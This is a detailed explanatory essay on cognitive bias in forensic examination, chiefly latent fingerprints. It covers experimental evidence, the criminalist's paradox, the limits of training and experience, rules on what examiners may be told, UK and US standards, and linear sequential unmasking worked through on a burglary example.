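Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko's 2019 systematic review covered 29 studies of cognitive bias in forensic science, 11 of them on latent prints. They judged two of the 29 too flawed to provide useful evidence. Among the studies of practitioners and trainees, nine of the 11 that tested the effect of information about the suspect or the crime found one, as did all four that tested the effect of knowing a previous decision.

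Both authors were staff members of the Innocence Project (2019), an organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people, but they acknowledged the research's weaknesses. Curley and colleagues repeat their main criticisms: many samples were too small, some researchers used statistical tests that did not suit their data, and none explained how they had randomly assigned participants to groups.

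The review is good evidence that outside information can influence forensic examiners, but a laboratory can't use it to estimate how many of its decisions have changed as a result. The count of nine out of 11 gives a study of six people the same weight as a study of 70, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect. It will also be too high if researchers published positive results more readily than null ones.

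### From the experiments to casework

The two experiments by Dror and his colleagues tested too few examiners to estimate precisely how often outside information changes a decision. With four changes among five examiners, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. The five were also volunteers whose old cases the researchers could obtain without their knowledge, not a random sample of the profession.

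Dror considers covert testing essential because people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. He told Pacific Standard that watching him take a driving test would not show how he really drives. But neither of his experiments fully reproduced casework. The examiners in the Mayfield experiment believed the pair belonged to a notorious case that was already resolved, so a wrong answer would not have sent anyone to jail. Those in the confession and alibi experiment knew that someone would assess their answers, but not why.

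Context seems to matter mainly when the prints are hard to compare. Five of the six changes in the confession and alibi experiment were on difficult pairs. In an earlier experiment by Dror, Charlton and two colleagues, emotional stories and photographs made students more likely to see a match, but only when the prints were ambiguous. Context therefore probably doesn't affect most clear comparisons, but it may affect decisions about close non-matches from a database search.

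The practitioner experiments also show examiners moving away from identification more clearly than towards it. One reason is that an exclusion is easier to justify, as under the FBI's one discrepancy rule. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) found similar caution when they asked 43 experts and 86 novices to check six conclusions each. Some participants worked blind, while others saw conclusions attributed to a trained examiner or an internationally recognised expert. Experts who saw these conclusions gave fewer definite answers and made fewer errors than those who worked blind. In total, the experts made four errors and the novices made 46.

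This caution can still do harm, because a wrongly excluded suspect may be the person who committed the crime. Examiners already make this mistake far more often than the opposite one. In the original test by Ulery and colleagues, examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs they compared, while false identifications were very rare. Dror and Charlton's experiment does not show that hearing about a confession would make false identifications more common.

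### When the context is right

Some researchers argue that outside information should make examiners more accurate because it is often true, and there is experimental support for this. In *A biased opinion*, 48 students learned to compare fingerprints from expert commentaries and then judged 72 pairs, each with a DNA result. Half had unlimited time and half had two seconds per pair. Under time pressure, a misleading DNA result lowered accuracy where the students were otherwise doing well, and a correct one raised it where they were doing badly. Similarly, in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants were more accurate and confident when the context agreed with the truth, and less so when it did not.

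Curley and colleagues add that the samples examiners compare in real cases match more often than not. If so, information that favours the prosecution would push examiners towards the right answer more often than the wrong one. This may be true of suspects whom detectives have already found by other means, but not of a list of 50 database candidates, where at least 49 are usually wrong.

Even accurate context can create a problem, which the legal scholar William Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox. Suppose a suspect has confessed, and confessions of this kind are true 80% of the time. The examiner cannot decide from the ridges alone, so she relies on the confession and reports an identification. She will be right in 80% of such cases, and in an experiment that counted correct answers, the context would appear to have helped her.

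The jury, however, hears about both a confession and a fingerprint identification. The confession alone makes the odds of guilt four to one. If the jurors believe that the examiner worked independently, and that an identification is 100 times as likely if the suspect is the source, they will raise the odds to 400 to one, a probability of 99.75%. The true probability is still 80%, because the identification added no information about guilt.

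Curley and colleagues cite the case of Josiah Sutton, who was wrongfully convicted of rape. The victim's identification of Sutton influenced the interpretation of the DNA evidence, and the DNA result may in turn have influenced her testimony. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) review research in which confessions also distorted the perceptions and memories of lay witnesses. A single false confession can therefore produce several pieces of evidence that appear to support one another.

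Relying on context also does the most harm when the context is wrong. Someone who has falsely confessed needs an examiner who will notice that the prints differ. An examiner who relies on the confession whenever the prints are unclear will be right in most cases, but she will be wrong when the confession is false, which is when her independent opinion matters most.

Examiners need some information about a case. Rudin and Inman argue that without it, examiners may run useless tests or answer the wrong question. Budowle and colleagues point out that context also helps a laboratory decide which of many samples to examine first. But a laboratory can use a detective's account to choose the samples without showing that account to the person who compares them.

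## Whether awareness, experience and technology remove bias

Keeping case details away from the person who compares the prints takes staff and time. A laboratory manager could more cheaply warn examiners about bias, give the hard cases to senior staff, or buy better software. Many examiners think of bias as mainly other people's problem, and to anyone who thinks this way, these options look sufficient.

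### What examiners believe about their own bias

Kukucka, Kassin, Zapf and Dror surveyed about 400 forensic examiners in 21 countries for *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (2017). About seven in ten agreed that bias was a cause for concern in forensic science. About half said the same of their own discipline, and only about a quarter thought that bias affected their own judgments. Most believed that examiners could reduce bias by trying to set their expectations aside, and fewer than half supported blind testing.

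Psychologists call this pattern the bias blind spot: people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. It is not limited to forensic science, according to research at Carnegie Mellon and three other universities described in *Researchers Find Everyone Has a Bias Blind Spot* (Rea, 2015). One explanation, tested in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022), is that people rely more on introspection when they assess themselves. An examiner who asks herself whether a confession swayed her will remember studying the ridges and conclude that it didn't. John Massey, who verified the Mayfield identification, said he had felt no pressure to agree with his colleague, according to Pacific Standard. He may well have been sincere, but he would remember the comparison the same way if his colleague's conclusion had influenced him without his noticing.

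Another explanation is that people with a large blind spot really are less biased than others. The survey can't rule this out for any one examiner. A DNA analyst may be right that bite-mark comparison is more prone to bias, and an examiner whose laboratory withholds case details from her has good reason to trust her own work. But most examiners cannot be less biased than the typical examiner.

No comparable survey of detectives appears to exist. Jones (2018) asked members of the public how much bias would affect various people watching a crime, live or on video. Respondents showed a bias blind spot about themselves and, depending on their attitude to the police, about police officers too. Their answers may help explain how jurors respond to an officer's evidence, but they do not show how officers see their own bias.

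*Experts Are Not Immune from Cognitive Biases* (Epstein, 2021) summarises six mistaken beliefs about bias that Dror published in 2020. One is the blind spot. The others are that bias affects only dishonest people, that it affects only incompetent people, that experts are immune, that technology prevents it, and that a person who knows about a bias can overcome it by willpower.

Martin Leadbetter, then chairman of the Fingerprint Society in Britain, wrote in a 2007 letter quoted by Pacific Standard that an examiner swayed by stories and gory images was either "totally incapable" of the work or so immature that he should look for a job at Disneyland. A manager who agrees with Leadbetter will treat a biased decision as a personal failing, which gives examiners a good reason not to report that they have seen case information they should not have seen.

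### Warnings and training

The simplest warning tells examiners to ignore what they have heard. Four of the five examiners in Dror and Charlton's "Mayfield" experiment changed their decisions despite that instruction. Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that trying to suppress a bias can even strengthen it, because an examiner who checks that she is not thinking about a confession has to keep it in mind. The argument comes from general psychology, and it is less certain that suppression strengthens bias in casework than that the instruction fails to help.

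Official guidance still relies partly on awareness. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, tells investigators to try to be aware of their unconscious biases and minimise them. It also recommends supervision and advice from colleagues, which at least bring in another person. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review by Neal and colleagues concluded that awareness and warnings are not enough to reduce confirmation bias in criminal investigations. The review found more promise in asking people to consider why their theory might be wrong.

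Lenz and colleagues tested this approach on 293 current and future German police officers. The officers read about a real Dutch murder case in which a court had convicted an innocent man. The man had a history that made him look guilty, and he had confessed. Half of the officers named the likeliest suspect and listed the evidence against him, while the other half wrote two accounts of what might have happened. All of them then learned that the man could have reached the park no earlier than seven minutes before the crime's latest possible end. Half had to list ways this new evidence supported their first analysis, and half had to list ways it contradicted that analysis.

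The instructions did not change how guilty the officers thought the man was. The average ratings in the four groups ranged from 42 to 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. The data were about six times as likely if asking officers to name a suspect rather than reconstruct events had no effect on the ratings as they were if it had one.

The instructions did seem to affect the next steps officers proposed. Those who had reconstructed events proposed more steps aimed at the evidence, and those who had looked for contradictions proposed more steps that could disprove a theory. This could matter in a real investigation, because the next steps determine what evidence the court eventually sees. But when Lenz and colleagues analysed only the 237 officers who had followed both instructions properly, these effects shrank and lost their statistical support. If the instructions had caused the improvement, it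 should have been at least as large among the officers who followed them. The two people who scored the proposed steps also agreed on only a little over half of them.

The case may not have been a strong test, because there was not much bias to remove. In a pilot, 36 members of the public saw only the initial evidence and gave the innocent man an average guilt rating of 51, compared with 41 for an unknown person. With so few participants, that gap was too small to show that they had settled on him as the culprit.

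Other experiments give mixed results. *Have you considered the opposite?* tested 100 sworn police officers, comparing those told to consider the opposite with those given no such instruction, and reports a promising effect on the alternative hypotheses they wrote down. But officers told to think of alternatives might write down more of them without taking any seriously. Lenz and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Brien in which asking people to argue against their own theory reduced confirmation bias, but asking them only to think of other theories did not. Maegherman and colleagues found that an instruction to falsify made people consider more of the exonerating evidence but did not change their view of the defendant's guilt.

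Staff can learn to define confirmation bias and still decide cases as before, so a quiz at the end of a training course provides very little evidence that their decisions have changed. To find out whether they have, the laboratory would have to give examiners comparable pairs of prints before and after the course, some with misleading case details, and see whether the details had less effect the second time. Training may still be worthwhile, because examiners who think they are immune to bias have little reason to cooperate when the laboratory starts withholding information from them, and a good course could change their minds.

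### Experience

In *The Forensic Confirmation Bias*, van den Eeden, de Poot and van Koppen (2019) compared experts with novices. They had 58 crime scene investigators and 36 forensic science students examine a mock scene in which a female mannequin hung in a stairwell. They designed the scene to suggest either suicide or murder. They told some participants that the woman had killed herself, told others that she had died violently, and gave the rest no information.

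In *The Effects of Bias on Crime Scene Investigators*, Luther reports that participants had 30 minutes to explore the scene through a detailed panoramic image and choose which traces to secure. Most people in both groups first thought the death was a suicide but changed their minds after looking around. The information they were given beforehand affected their first impressions and the number of traces they chose, and those told of a violent death chose the most. The students were more confident in their first impressions and secured more of the crime-related traces.

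The experiment provides no evidence that experience protects investigators from bias. However, it did not isolate the effect of experience, because the students had taken classes on cognitive bias and the investigators knew little or nothing about it. The classes might have helped the students find relevant traces, but so might their recent laboratory training. There were also only 36 students, about 12 for each of the three versions of the information, which is too few to detect a modest difference in how strongly the information affected students and investigators. In the team's earlier experiment, *Forensic expectations* (2016), prior information changed how experienced investigators interpreted a scene but did not greatly change which traces they secured.

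Fingerprint examiners can fairly say that experience reduces error. In the study by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, novices made nearly six times as many errors per person as experts. But error rates measure accuracy, not susceptibility to bias, which is how much an examiner's answers change when the evidence stays the same and only the irrelevant information changes.

An experienced examiner's low error rate does not show that she is immune to bias. Suppose she judges 95% of a set of pairs correctly without case details and 85% with misleading ones, while a student judges 70% and 60% correctly. The examiner is much more accurate than the student, but the misleading details lower both their scores by ten percentage points.

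Experience may still give some indirect protection against bias. Case information seems to influence difficult comparisons most, and a comparison that is hard for a student may be easy for an expert. Managers who send the hardest prints to senior staff undo some of this benefit, because those prints are difficult for everybody.

Dror argues that experience can even increase bias, because experts have stronger expectations and attend more selectively. Epstein repeats Dror's example of a pathologist who knows that deaths by hanging are usually suicides and may look less carefully for signs of the rare homicide. Her expectation is sound and will usually lead her to the right conclusion. An AFIS examiner who has learned that the true match is usually near the top of the list is in a similar position.

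The evidence that experience increases bias is weaker than the evidence that it fails to protect against it. Lenz and colleagues found no link between years of police work and the guilt ratings, but their participants averaged only three years. Officers who had worked in criminal investigation, however, rated the innocent man about nine points guiltier than the others did. They may have learned on the job to suspect people like him, or suspicious people may choose that work.

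Examiners also point to their accountability. They sign their reports, testify under oath and can lose their careers over a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that accountability can reduce automation bias. But it only works in a laboratory if somebody discovers the mistakes, and nobody at the FBI discovered the Mayfield error until the Spanish police had found the right man. If a laboratory judges its staff by how many cases they help to solve, accountability may even push them towards an identification.

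### Technology

Software keeps some case information out of the comparison. An algorithm that receives only two images gives them the same score whether or not the suspect has confessed, and will give the same score again next month, which no examiner can guarantee. But people decide what goes into the software and interpret the result, and they may know about the confession.

In a toxicology example that Epstein takes from Dror's 2020 paper, a laboratory receives samples from a dead man with a note that he had a history of heroin use. The toxicologist skips the usual broad screening and tests only for a few drugs related to heroin. The instruments measure those drugs correctly, but if fentanyl killed the man, nobody finds it, and nothing in the printout shows that anything is missing.

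In a database search, an expectation can enter at four points.

| Step | What a person decides | How an expectation could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Which print or video frame to search, and whether to search again | A detective who suspects someone tries more frames until the man appears |
| Encoding | Which features to mark, or how to crop and edit a picture | An examiner who has seen the suspect's print marks features that fit it |
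| Threshold | The minimum score and the length of the list | After an empty result, an investigator lowers the threshold until the search returns somebody |
| Reading | Whether any candidate matches | A reviewer sees more likeness in the candidate with the highest score |

Repeated searches are risky even if nobody has a suspect in mind. If a search for someone who is not in the database returns a false candidate 1% of the time, searching with ten different frames can raise the chance of getting at least one false candidate to as much as 10%. The detective who receives the name may never hear about the nine searches that found nobody.

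Terry Green coded the latent print for the search before seeing Mayfield's print, so Mayfield's print could not have affected that coding. But when an examiner codes a latent again after seeing a suspect's print, the suspect's print could influence the new coding. Analysts make comparable choices when they set the inputs for DNA software.

When investigators read the search results, the software itself creates an expectation. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that participants, who were not trained examiners, rated whichever of three faces had the highest confidence score as most like the perpetrator, even though the scores were assigned at random. A more accurate program would make the top score a better guide, but it would also give users more reason to stop checking and leave them less prepared for the occasional wrong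 answer.

Dror also warns that software can have biases of its own. Bias in software often means that a program makes more errors for some groups of people than for others. This is a separate problem from a user's confirmation bias, and a developer can reduce it without affecting the user's bias.

Governments often answer such concerns by requiring a person to make the final decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight. One, a Washington State law, lets agencies use face recognition in certain cases if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green found that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors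 shift the blame for a bad tool onto the employee who used it.

Green writes about government algorithms in general. People do sometimes catch a computer's mistakes, as child-protection staff in Allegheny County did, but a face examiner has much less information to check the software against. Even professionals have averaged error rates of around 30% in simulated searches.

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to publish evidence that its form of human oversight works and to obtain public approval. A crime laboratory could produce some of that evidence by giving its examiners candidate lists that do not contain the true source and counting how often they select a candidate.

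## Deciding what the examiner is allowed to know

If warnings, experience and software don't stop case information from influencing an examiner, a laboratory can still keep the information away from her. Someone then has to decide what she may see. She needs some information, such as what surface a print was on, because a print on the curved neck of a bottle looks different from the same finger's print on a window.

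Discussions usually start with the definition of task-relevant information published in 2015 by the US National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the Justice Department until 2017. Information is task-relevant if an examiner needs it to draw a conclusion about the question at issue from the physical evidence submitted, by correctly applying an accepted method. A confession is not task-relevant because, although it may help to show who committed the crime, an examiner who uses it is no longer drawing her conclusion from the print.

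The commission's view was that examiners should rely solely on task-relevant information. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015), a post on a blog about forensic science and law, connects this rule with the statistical idea of conditional independence. To apply the idea to a fingerprint, suppose first that the suspect left it, and then that somebody else did. A fact is irrelevant to the comparison if, in both cases, learning it would not change the ridge detail one expects to see:

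P(ridge detail | who left it, fact) = P(ridge detail | who left it)

This holds for a confession. It does not hold for the curve of the bottle, which makes distortion more likely whoever held it.

### Sorting a case file

Suppose that police investigating a burglary find a latent print on the neck of a wine bottle. An AFIS search returns a man with a criminal record, detectives question him, and he confesses. The file might contain these items:

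| Item in the file | Does the print examiner need it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The print was on the curved neck of a bottle | Yes | The curve can distort the ridges |
| A technician developed it with powder and lifted it with tape | Yes | The method affects how ridges and pores look |
| The man confessed | No | A confession does not change what his fingers look like |
| He has two burglary convictions | No | They affect how likely he was to be there, not the ridges |
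| The detective thinks his cousin helped him | No | The case manager may need it, to request the cousin's prints |
| The search score and rank | No | The software worked them out from the same ridge detail |
| Another laboratory found his DNA on the bottle | No | This is separate evidence for the court to weigh |

Information that is irrelevant to the comparison can still be vital to the case. In one task in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, 148 members of the public compared a robber's face with those of three candidates. The researchers randomly assigned a different history to each candidate: one had committed similar crimes, one was already in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Among participants who picked a candidate, the most common choice was the man described as having committed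 similar crimes.

A detective should find out whether a candidate was in prison on the day of a robbery, because that would rule him out. But it has no bearing on whether two photographs show the same face. If the examiner rejects him for that reason without saying so, the detective will wrongly think that the faces looked different.

### Where relevance is disputed

It is harder to decide what the examiner should know in a death investigation. A pathologist usually has to give a cause of death, such as a head injury, and a manner of death, such as accident or homicide. A fall and a blow can leave similar injuries, so when a child dies, the pathologist may need to know what the carer said happened to judge whether the injuries fit that account. It is less clear whether the pathologist should also know that the carer has a conviction for violence. That fact may make homicide more likely, but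 it does not come from the body. If the pathologist relies on it and the jury also hears about it, the jury may give it too much weight.

The same face recognition paper cites research by Dror and colleagues in which bias affected autopsy outcomes. One compromise is for pathologists to record what they find in the body before reading the statements, and to identify in the report any conclusion that depends on them.

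Deciding what the examiner may know is much easier once the laboratory has settled which question it is answering. In its guidance on interpretation, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) for England and Wales separates questions about the source of a trace from questions about the activity that left it. Whose fingerprint is on a knife is a source question, and the examiner can answer it without witness statements. Whether that person stabbed somebody with the knife or only washed it is an activity question, and answering it requires knowing what each side says happened. The Regulator warns that opinions about activity are particularly likely to change when the background information does.

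The same information can also be relevant to one person's work but not to another's. The scientist planning the examination can use footage of an assault to see where the attacker's hands touched the victim's coat, and so where to look for DNA. The analyst who interprets the resulting DNA profile is unlikely to need the footage.

Deciding what to tell examiners is harder when another laboratory has reached a conflicting result. After the Mayfield error, the Inspector General wanted the FBI to find out why another laboratory disagreed and to have new examiners repeat the work. New examiners who know the objection in advance may look for reasons to accept or dismiss it, but if they never hear it, they may overlook the part of the print that caused the dispute. The case manager can withhold the objection until the new examiners have recorded their own conclusions, then ask them to address it.

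Even the fact that a suspect came from a database search is hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant to the examiner's work. On one view, it only lowers the odds, before any comparison, that he left the print, and those odds are for the court to assess. But an examiner who reports an identification instead of a likelihood ratio must decide how much agreement is enough, and she should require more after a database search. Telling her about the search warns her to expect close non-matches, but it may also make her trust the software's choice. A laboratory could avoid this dilemma by applying the stricter standard to every comparison.

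### Why a confession can count twice

The main argument for the rule is the criminalist's paradox, in which a court hears both a confession and an identification that the confession influenced. Likelihood ratios show how far this can distort the result. Suppose that the other evidence in the burglary puts the odds that the man left the print at one to 100. His confession is 50 times as likely if he left it as if he didn't. The print is smudged, and the ridge detail is only four times as likely if he left it. Because the confession and the ridge detail are conditionally independent, the court can multiply the figures:

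1/100 × 50 × 4 = 2

The odds are two to one, a probability of about 67%. Now suppose that the examiner knows about the confession and unintentionally gives it full weight in her own assessment. She reports that the ridge detail is 200 times as likely if the man left the print, which is 50 times four. The court assumes that her figure describes the ridges alone, and multiplies it by the confession:

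1/100 × 50 × 200 = 100

The odds are now 100 to 1, or about 99%. A jury might well acquit at 67% and convict at 99%, although the evidence is the same. Few fingerprint examiners report a number, but a confession still counts twice when it changes a borderline comparison from inconclusive to identification.

A confession's influence on the examiner is harder to detect if the jury never hears the confession. A judge may exclude it because the police obtained it by threats, but it still affects the verdict through the identification, and the defence has no obvious reason to challenge its influence there.

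*More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* gives a statistical version of the objection that context can make examiners more accurate. Statisticians often choose a biased estimator, one that is off target on average, because its estimates tend to fall closer to the true value. But the court has to combine the examiner's opinion with the other evidence, and an examiner who has been told of a confession can't tell the court how much it influenced her, because she doesn't know.

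Courts do not always exclude evidence that may have this problem. In *R v Rogers* (2013), a police officer identified the accused from photographs after learning of a DNA match. The Court of Appeal in England rejected the argument that admitting the identification had made the trial unfair or the conviction unsafe. Laboratories and police forces therefore can't count on a judge to remove the effect later.

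### Who does the filtering

*Cognitive bias effects relevant to forensic science examinations* (2015, last updated in 2020), guidance from the Forensic Science Regulator, describes one way to divide the work. A lead scientist acts as case manager, receives the full story from the investigating officer and plans the examination. The analyst receives only what she needs for her stage, and avoids direct contact with the officer until she has made her assessment. If someone accidentally tells her that the suspect has confessed, she informs the lead scientist, who decides how to manage the risk of bias. Both keep dated and timed records of what the analyst learned, so that a court can check the order of events.

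The lead scientist then interprets the results in light of the whole case, but should accept the analyst's conclusions. Otherwise, the confession could influence the analysis through the lead scientist, who was supposed to keep it out.

A case manager can also be biased. If he believes the detective's theory, he may send the examiner only the items that could support it, and she will have no way of knowing. To address this, the Regulator recommends that the person planning the work consider the defence's account as well as the prosecution's.

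The filter fails if the laboratory's own paperwork gives examiners the information. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *Do evidence submission forms expose latent print examiners to task-irrelevant information?*, examined 97 forms that police use to send evidence to 148 accredited American laboratories. Many included requests for information not directly relevant to comparing latent prints, and 16 (16.5%) included requests for information that seemed to have a high potential for bias and no discernible relevance. CSAFE, which supported the research, says the details the researchers looked for included a suspect's criminal history, race and age.

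The 16.5% figure is a share of forms, not laboratories, since some laboratories used the same form. It also doesn't measure how often examiners received biasing information. A clerk may remove the form before the examiner sees the evidence, and a detective may write "suspect confessed" in the margin of a form that has no field for such information. Still, a form is easy to change. A laboratory can put the surface, the development method and the image details on one sheet for the examiner, and everything else on another for the case manager.

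*What types of information can and do latent print examiners review?* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2023), a later survey of 284 practising examiners, found that 90.5% could see the type of offence and 76.1% the suspect's name. Neither suggests an answer the way a confession does, and Hall and Player's experiment found no clear effect of the type of offence on experts. But examiners could work just as well from a case number as from a name, which can suggest the suspect's ethnicity or, in a small town, belong to someone they know.

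Scene work is harder to separate from laboratory work. *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025), from OSAC, an American organisation run by NIST that promotes forensic standards, notes that some agencies send their fingerprint examiners to crime scenes while others shield them from details of the scene. An examiner who lifts a print from a bedroom wall has seen the blood and probably talked to the detectives, and no form can remove that knowledge. The simplest remedy is for her to record the surface and how she lifted the print, then pass the comparison to a colleague who stayed in the laboratory.

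### Laboratories without spare staff

A small laboratory does not need a full-time case manager. An evidence clerk can do most of the filtering with the two-sheet form, keeping the second sheet until the examiner has recorded her conclusion. If there are two examiners, each can manage the other's cases. But a colleague who has read the file can no longer verify the conclusion blind, so the laboratory has to send that check to someone outside, which the Regulator allows.

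An examiner who works alone has to rely on the police to withhold information she shouldn't see. The Forensic Science Regulator advises the officer and the examiner to agree beforehand on what the officer will send and when. The officer should not mention, for example, that the suspect has admitted the crime or that there is already a DNA match. The wording of a request can reveal just as much. An officer who asks whether "suspect A (the stabber)" is carrying anything in a video has already told the examiner what to look for. If the examiner's first finding may change once she sees the reference material, she should tell the officer, so that detectives don't act on the finding too early.

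### Which standards bind

A laboratory's legal duty to filter information depends on where it is. These are the main documents:

| Document | Status | What it contains on case information or bias |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, version 2 (October 2025) | Binding in England and Wales | A duty to guard against bias in fingerprint comparison, and a recommendation to hold back irrelevant information |
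| UK guidance on cognitive bias (2020) | Advisory | The lead scientist's role and advice for police officers |
| UK guidance on interpretation (January 2026) | Advisory | Advice to reduce bias and to obtain enough information for activity questions |
| ISO 21043, part 4 (2025) | Voluntary unless a law, contract or accreditation body adopts it | General requirements for interpreting forensic findings |
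| US commission's document (2015) | Advisory | The definition of task-relevant information |
| OSAC and ASB standards | Voluntary unless a law, contract or accreditation body adopts them | Varies by discipline |

The binding code is the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), which Parliament approved and took effect on October 2, 2025. It requires laboratories that compare fingerprints to have procedures to guard against cognitive bias and to include some blind checking in their checks. When planning an examination, the practitioner must, as far as practicable, ask for all the task-relevant information and consider releasing other information in phases. But the code only recommends withholding irrelevant information until the examiner has finished the stages it might influence.

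A laboratory that gives its examiners the whole file does not automatically break the Code, but it must be able to show what other protection it has. The Regulator's examples are blind examination or verification, and training and awareness. Training and awareness offer much weaker protection, because warnings have had little effect in experiments.

Practitioners must declare in their reports whether they comply with the Code, which gives defence lawyers a starting point. The Regulator can investigate and issue a compliance notice if somebody's work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or a trial. By December 2025, 60 of the 63 organisations accredited under the first version were also accredited under the second, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Newsletter Number 7* (2025). Fingerprint comparison was one of three activities given extra time to meet some of the new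 requirements. The Code does not yet apply to the forensic examination of dead bodies, where relevance is most disputed.

The two guidance documents are less binding, because a laboratory may depart from them if it can show that it meets the Code in another way. The bias guidance is older than the Forensic Science Regulator's legal powers, but the Regulator treats it as valid until a replacement appears. ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science, is not among the standards used to judge compliance with the Code. The Regulator describes the 2026 interpretation guidance as broadly compatible with part 4 of that standard and more specific in places.

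The United States has no national equivalent of the Code. The Academy Standards Board (ASB), part of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, publishes standards, and OSAC keeps a registry of those it recommends, but neither can compel a laboratory to follow them. In September 2025, OSAC approved a medium-priority call for more research into how case information affects fingerprint examiners. It suggested the results might support new documents, including specific recommendations on the order in which examiners receive information. An American lawyer who wants to know what an examiner was supposed to see should therefore start with the laboratory's written procedures and the terms of its accreditation.

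## Recording the evidence before seeing the candidate

A case manager can keep a confession from a fingerprint examiner, but not the candidate's print, because she needs it to make the comparison. That print can also bias her by suggesting features that the latent print does not show, as happened in the Mayfield case. Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) addresses this by requiring the examiner to record what the latent print shows before she sees the candidate's, and to account for anything she changes afterwards.

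### Three versions of the procedure

Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed the first version of this procedure, for DNA, in *Sequential Unmasking*. Under their proposal, the analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample and writes down which genetic markers would include or exclude a person as a contributor. If she expects to find a known person's DNA, such as the victim's in a sexual assault case, she looks at that profile next. She sees a suspect's profile only after the laboratory has calculated what share of people would fit. A case manager keeps the rest of the file from her. Laboratories already interpret samples without a suspect's profile when they have no suspect and search a database.

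Sequential unmasking let the analyst change her first interpretation as often as she liked, provided she documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because documenting a biased change only makes it easier to spot. They proposed LSU, which adds limits on revision, and suggested three forms these could take:

- The laboratory caps the number of changes, perhaps as a proportion of the original analysis.
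- Examiners may add features but not delete any.
- The limit depends on how confident the examiner was. She rates each judgement before seeing the exemplar, for example green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable. She may revise tentative judgements, but a change to a certain one goes to another examiner for blind review, or the laboratory forbids it.

The second rule would have done little in the Mayfield case, because it would have let Terry Green add the five nonexistent points on his chart. Confidence ratings are more promising, partly because examiners can also use them as a warning before the comparison starts. Dror and colleagues suggest that if an examiner marks most of a latent's features yellow or red, several examiners should mark the latent independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees an exemplar.

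The FBI laboratory eventually required examiners to record the latent print before seeing the candidate. *Cognitive and contextual influences in determination of latent fingerprint suitability* (Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, 2013) reports that the Netherlands Forensic Institute and the Dutch police also work in this order.

Dror and Jeff Kukucka published the expanded version, LSU-E, in 2021. LSU suits work that compares a trace with a reference sample, but a pathologist or a crime scene investigator often has nothing to compare. LSU-E therefore sets an order for all the information in a case, and aims to reduce both bias and random inconsistency between experts. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) defines its three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly an item pushes the examiner towards a particular conclusion.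 Objectivity is how little the item's meaning depends on who interprets it. Relevance is how essential the item is to the task.

The examiner always starts with the evidence itself. After that, she receives the less biasing, more objective and more relevant items first, and she never receives irrelevant ones. Dror gives the example of a detective who watches the camera footage before reading what the eyewitnesses said. For identifying disaster victims, *Operation Makalu air crash* ranks a photograph of the teeth as more objective than a dental chart, which already contains someone's interpretation.

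### A fingerprint case from start to finish

Suppose the wine bottle from the burglary reaches a laboratory that uses LSU with confidence ratings. The examiner opens only the image of the latent print. She knows just that it came from the curved neck of a bottle and that a technician developed it with powder. She marks 12 minutiae and records whether each ridge ends or splits. She rates seven green, three yellow and two red. She also notes the distorted areas and decides that the latent is good enough to support an identification. The software saves a dated copy that she can't overwrite.

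A colleague then runs the AFIS search. The search may use only some of her points, because software vendors often advise against marking certain areas, such as the centre of the pattern. The file therefore keeps the search coding separately from the full markup. The colleague passes her the candidates without their scores, and one of them looks close. Nine of her 12 points agree with his print as she first recorded them, but she wants to make these changes:

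| Point | Recorded before the search | Reading after seeing the exemplar | What the procedure requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ridge ends (green) | Ridge splits | Another examiner reads the latent without seeing the exemplar or her markup |
| 8 | Ridge splits (yellow) | Ridge ends | She may change it and must give a reason |
| 11 | Ridge ends (red) | Not a real feature | She may withdraw it and must give a reason |
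| 13 and 14 | Not marked | Two ridge endings in a smudged area | She may add them, labelled as found after she saw the exemplar |

If the second examiner also thinks the ridge at point 3 splits, the first examiner can change her reading, and the file keeps both versions. If he thinks it ends, the two prints still differ there, and she can't identify the candidate unless she can explain the difference.

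Suppose he agrees with the change. A chart of the result would show 13 matching points, but the record shows that she found nine of them before she saw the candidate, then revised two and added two afterwards. A verifier or a defence expert can then ask whether the nine would be enough on their own. If not, the identification depends on features that the exemplar may have suggested to her.

### Filling in the worksheet

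Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed a worksheet for applying LSU-E to the whole file. For each item, the user enters the source, rates the item from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings and writes down how the laboratory will limit the item's influence. Low numbers are better, so the table gives the last two criteria as subjectivity and irrelevance. The table's ratings for the burglary are the ones Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest for each type of information.

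| Item and source | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | How the laboratory handles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent print, from the bottle | 1 | 3 | 1 | The examiner documents it before anything else |
| Candidate's exemplar, from the database | 4 | 4 | 1 | She sees it once she has documented the latent |
| Search ranks and scores, from AFIS | 4 | 4 | 3 | A colleague shuffles the candidates and holds the ranks and scores back until she has finished her initial analysis of them |
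| Confession, from the detective | 5 | 3 | 5 | The case manager withholds it |
| Burglary convictions, from police records | 4 | 4 | 5 | The case manager withholds them |
| DNA match, from another laboratory | 5 | 3 | 5 | The case manager withholds it |
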